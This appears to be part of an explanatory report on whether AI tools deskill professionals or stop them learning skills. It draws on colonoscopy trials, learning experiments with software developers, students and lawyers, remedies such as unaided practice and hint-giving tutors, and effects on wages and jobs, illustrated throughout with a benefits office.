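The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

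In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

However, AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to nearly double their examinations, taking patients from the waiting list, who may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded factors, such as how long each doctor spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a specialist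 at Stanford adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

The results with the AI switched on are another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had AI, as one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

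Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over an average of 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem is attention, and it might disappear soon after a doctor stops using the AI.

A Norwegian trial fits that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

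| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first period and the last. The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of that gain remained when they went back to working without it. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work, so any deskilling may be temporary.

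The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had up to two more years of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden some harm from the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The Polish drop is a reason to measure unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI makes experienced professionals worse.

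### Learning a skill with AI

Randomised experiments have tested more directly whether AI keeps people from learning a skill than whether it makes them lose one they already have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and all then took a quiz without AI.

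According to Anthropic, which ran the trial, developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who didn't averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that someone supervising an AI most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so more skilled developers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

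Larger experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) covers 1,222 people who worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who had AI and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

But a similar experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American students the same amount of time to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let some of them use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most had asked the AI to explain things, and they spent less of their time writing and more reading. The few who had mainly used AI to write the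 essay lost their advantage within the week.

The study closest to professional work involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, some of whom used an AI drafting tool for three months. The newsletter The Signal reports that when all the lawyers later worked without AI, those who had used it did 0.32 standard deviations better. Only the senior lawyers showed a lasting benefit, while the juniors had more good results but also more poor ones. This may be because a lawyer has to know enough to judge a draft before she can learn from it.

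*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises an experiment with about 1,000 high-school pupils that helps to explain the conflicting results, because it varied the design of the AI. Compared with pupils who never had AI, those who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as the pupils who never had AI.

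In both groups, practice scores were a poor measure of learning. A benefits office would likewise misjudge what a trainee has learned if it went by the work she produces with the tool.

### The case for leaving routine work to novices

Following the usual advice to automate routine steps may harm the staff who have most to learn, if people learn by doing the work themselves. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how a junior lawyer drafts a memo, a senior lawyer corrects it heavily, and the junior revises it. The firm may hardly need the memo, but the junior learns by constructing the argument.

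A trainee caseworker who adds up payslips for a year learns what ordinary payslips look like, and later notices an odd one without knowing why it seems odd. The sorting questions cover who is harmed if a step goes wrong but not who learns from doing it, so following them would mean automating the addition.

The medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran make a similar argument about doctors. According to 凤凰网, they think a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may be able to relearn the skill, but one who never learned it may not. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses and then learn from the ones they had missed. Now a chatbot can give them a nearly complete list at once.

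Some lost skills don't matter, though. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because better technology lets them handle many complications without open surgery. A caseworker may likewise never need to add up payslips by hand, but she needs to be able to recognise a suspicious one for as long as the office relies on her to catch the tool's errors.

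Much routine work also teaches little. Copying phone numbers doesn't improve a trainee's judgement of claims, and a trainee who never hears whether her work was right may only repeat her mistakes.

Support tools can also teach. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support, agents who had been using an AI assistant still worked faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a task did better later without it. The evidence that Tutor CoPilot builds tutors' skills is weaker. Wang and colleagues write that it does, but their trial measured results while tutors had access to the tool, so it can't show what they would have retained without it.

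An office can automate a routine step and still use it for training. For each step, it should ask an experienced caseworker what she learned from doing it. If she learned nothing, the software can do it. If she learned a skill, such as recognising forged letters, trainees should do that step by hand for some months, with the software checking their work afterwards.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

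Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." Several remedies are plausible, but researchers have tested them mainly on students and volunteers.

The most obvious way to keep skills is regular practice without the tool. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Bajaj and Sakran propose that trainee doctors handle some cases without AI, much as American regulators advise pilots to fly by hand from time to time. If a tool saves a caseworker 11 minutes a claim, doing four of the week's 40 claims unaided would take 44 minutes longer. If the office picks the four at random, it can also compare them with the other 36 to see whether the tool still helps and whether unaided work is getting worse.

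The Polish study is a reason not to rely on this alone. After AI was introduced, its doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, a much larger share than one claim in ten, yet their unaided detection rate was lower than before. If the drop was real, alternating between working with and without AI did not prevent it.

Under rotation, caseworkers would switch every few months between checking the software's decisions and deciding claims from scratch. Some staff would then always have recent practice at deciding claims, which matters if the system fails. No trial has shown how long a rotation should last or whether it preserves skill.

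There is better evidence for guidance that explains, provided people have to reach the answer themselves. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) describes experiments on decisions about nutrition. People who saw an AI's explanation but no recommendation learned more than people who got only minimal feedback on their choices, and a repeat with 270 people confirmed this. People who saw a recommendation together with its explanation made better choices at the time but showed no measurable learning. Explanations may therefore not teach caseworkers much unless the tool withholds its recommendation.

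Some tools are designed to make people think before they ask for help. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. How much they had reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they had asked. The paper suggests requiring a first attempt, delaying help or giving partial hints. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that made people reflect on how they were using the AI. People who got this feedback did about as well on a later unaided test as people who had never had AI.

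The most promising design for trainees is to have them do the work and the AI mark it. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The benefits office could have a trainee decide closed claims and let the software comment on what she missed, as the senior lawyer does with the memo. The comments should be specific. In another trial Fan describes, 329 students got AI feedback during a semester, and those given direct advice were far more likely to revise their work than those given only questions to reflect on.

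### What happens to pay and jobs

Automating part of a job also changes who can do the rest of it. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson examined four decades of data on American occupations. They found that wages rose and employment fell when automation removed a job's less expert tasks, and that the reverse happened when it removed the expert ones.

Automating part of a job can raise or lower its pay, depending on how many people are qualified for the work that remains. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed training, so fewer people could do the job and its pay rose. The inventory clerks lost the more demanding part of their work, so people with less training could do the job and its pay fell.

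The usual advice could therefore affect caseworkers in two opposite ways. Automating the date stamps and payment calculations leaves a job that requires more expertise, with better pay for those who keep it but fewer posts overall. A tool that carries expert strategies could have the opposite effect if it lets someone with a month's training do work that used to take five years to learn. The office would then recruit more easily, and its experienced staff would lose some bargaining power.

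These are averages across whole occupations, mostly from before generative AI. A public agency with fixed pay scales may respond by freezing recruitment or regrading posts instead. The averages also measure wages and employment, not the quality of decisions.

The first effect makes the training problem worse, because the job demands more expertise just as the simple work that taught it disappears. An office that automates its routine steps will probably have to pay trainees to do some work that software could do more cheaply. It may be reluctant to do so, since a caseworker it has trained for three years can take her skills to another employer.
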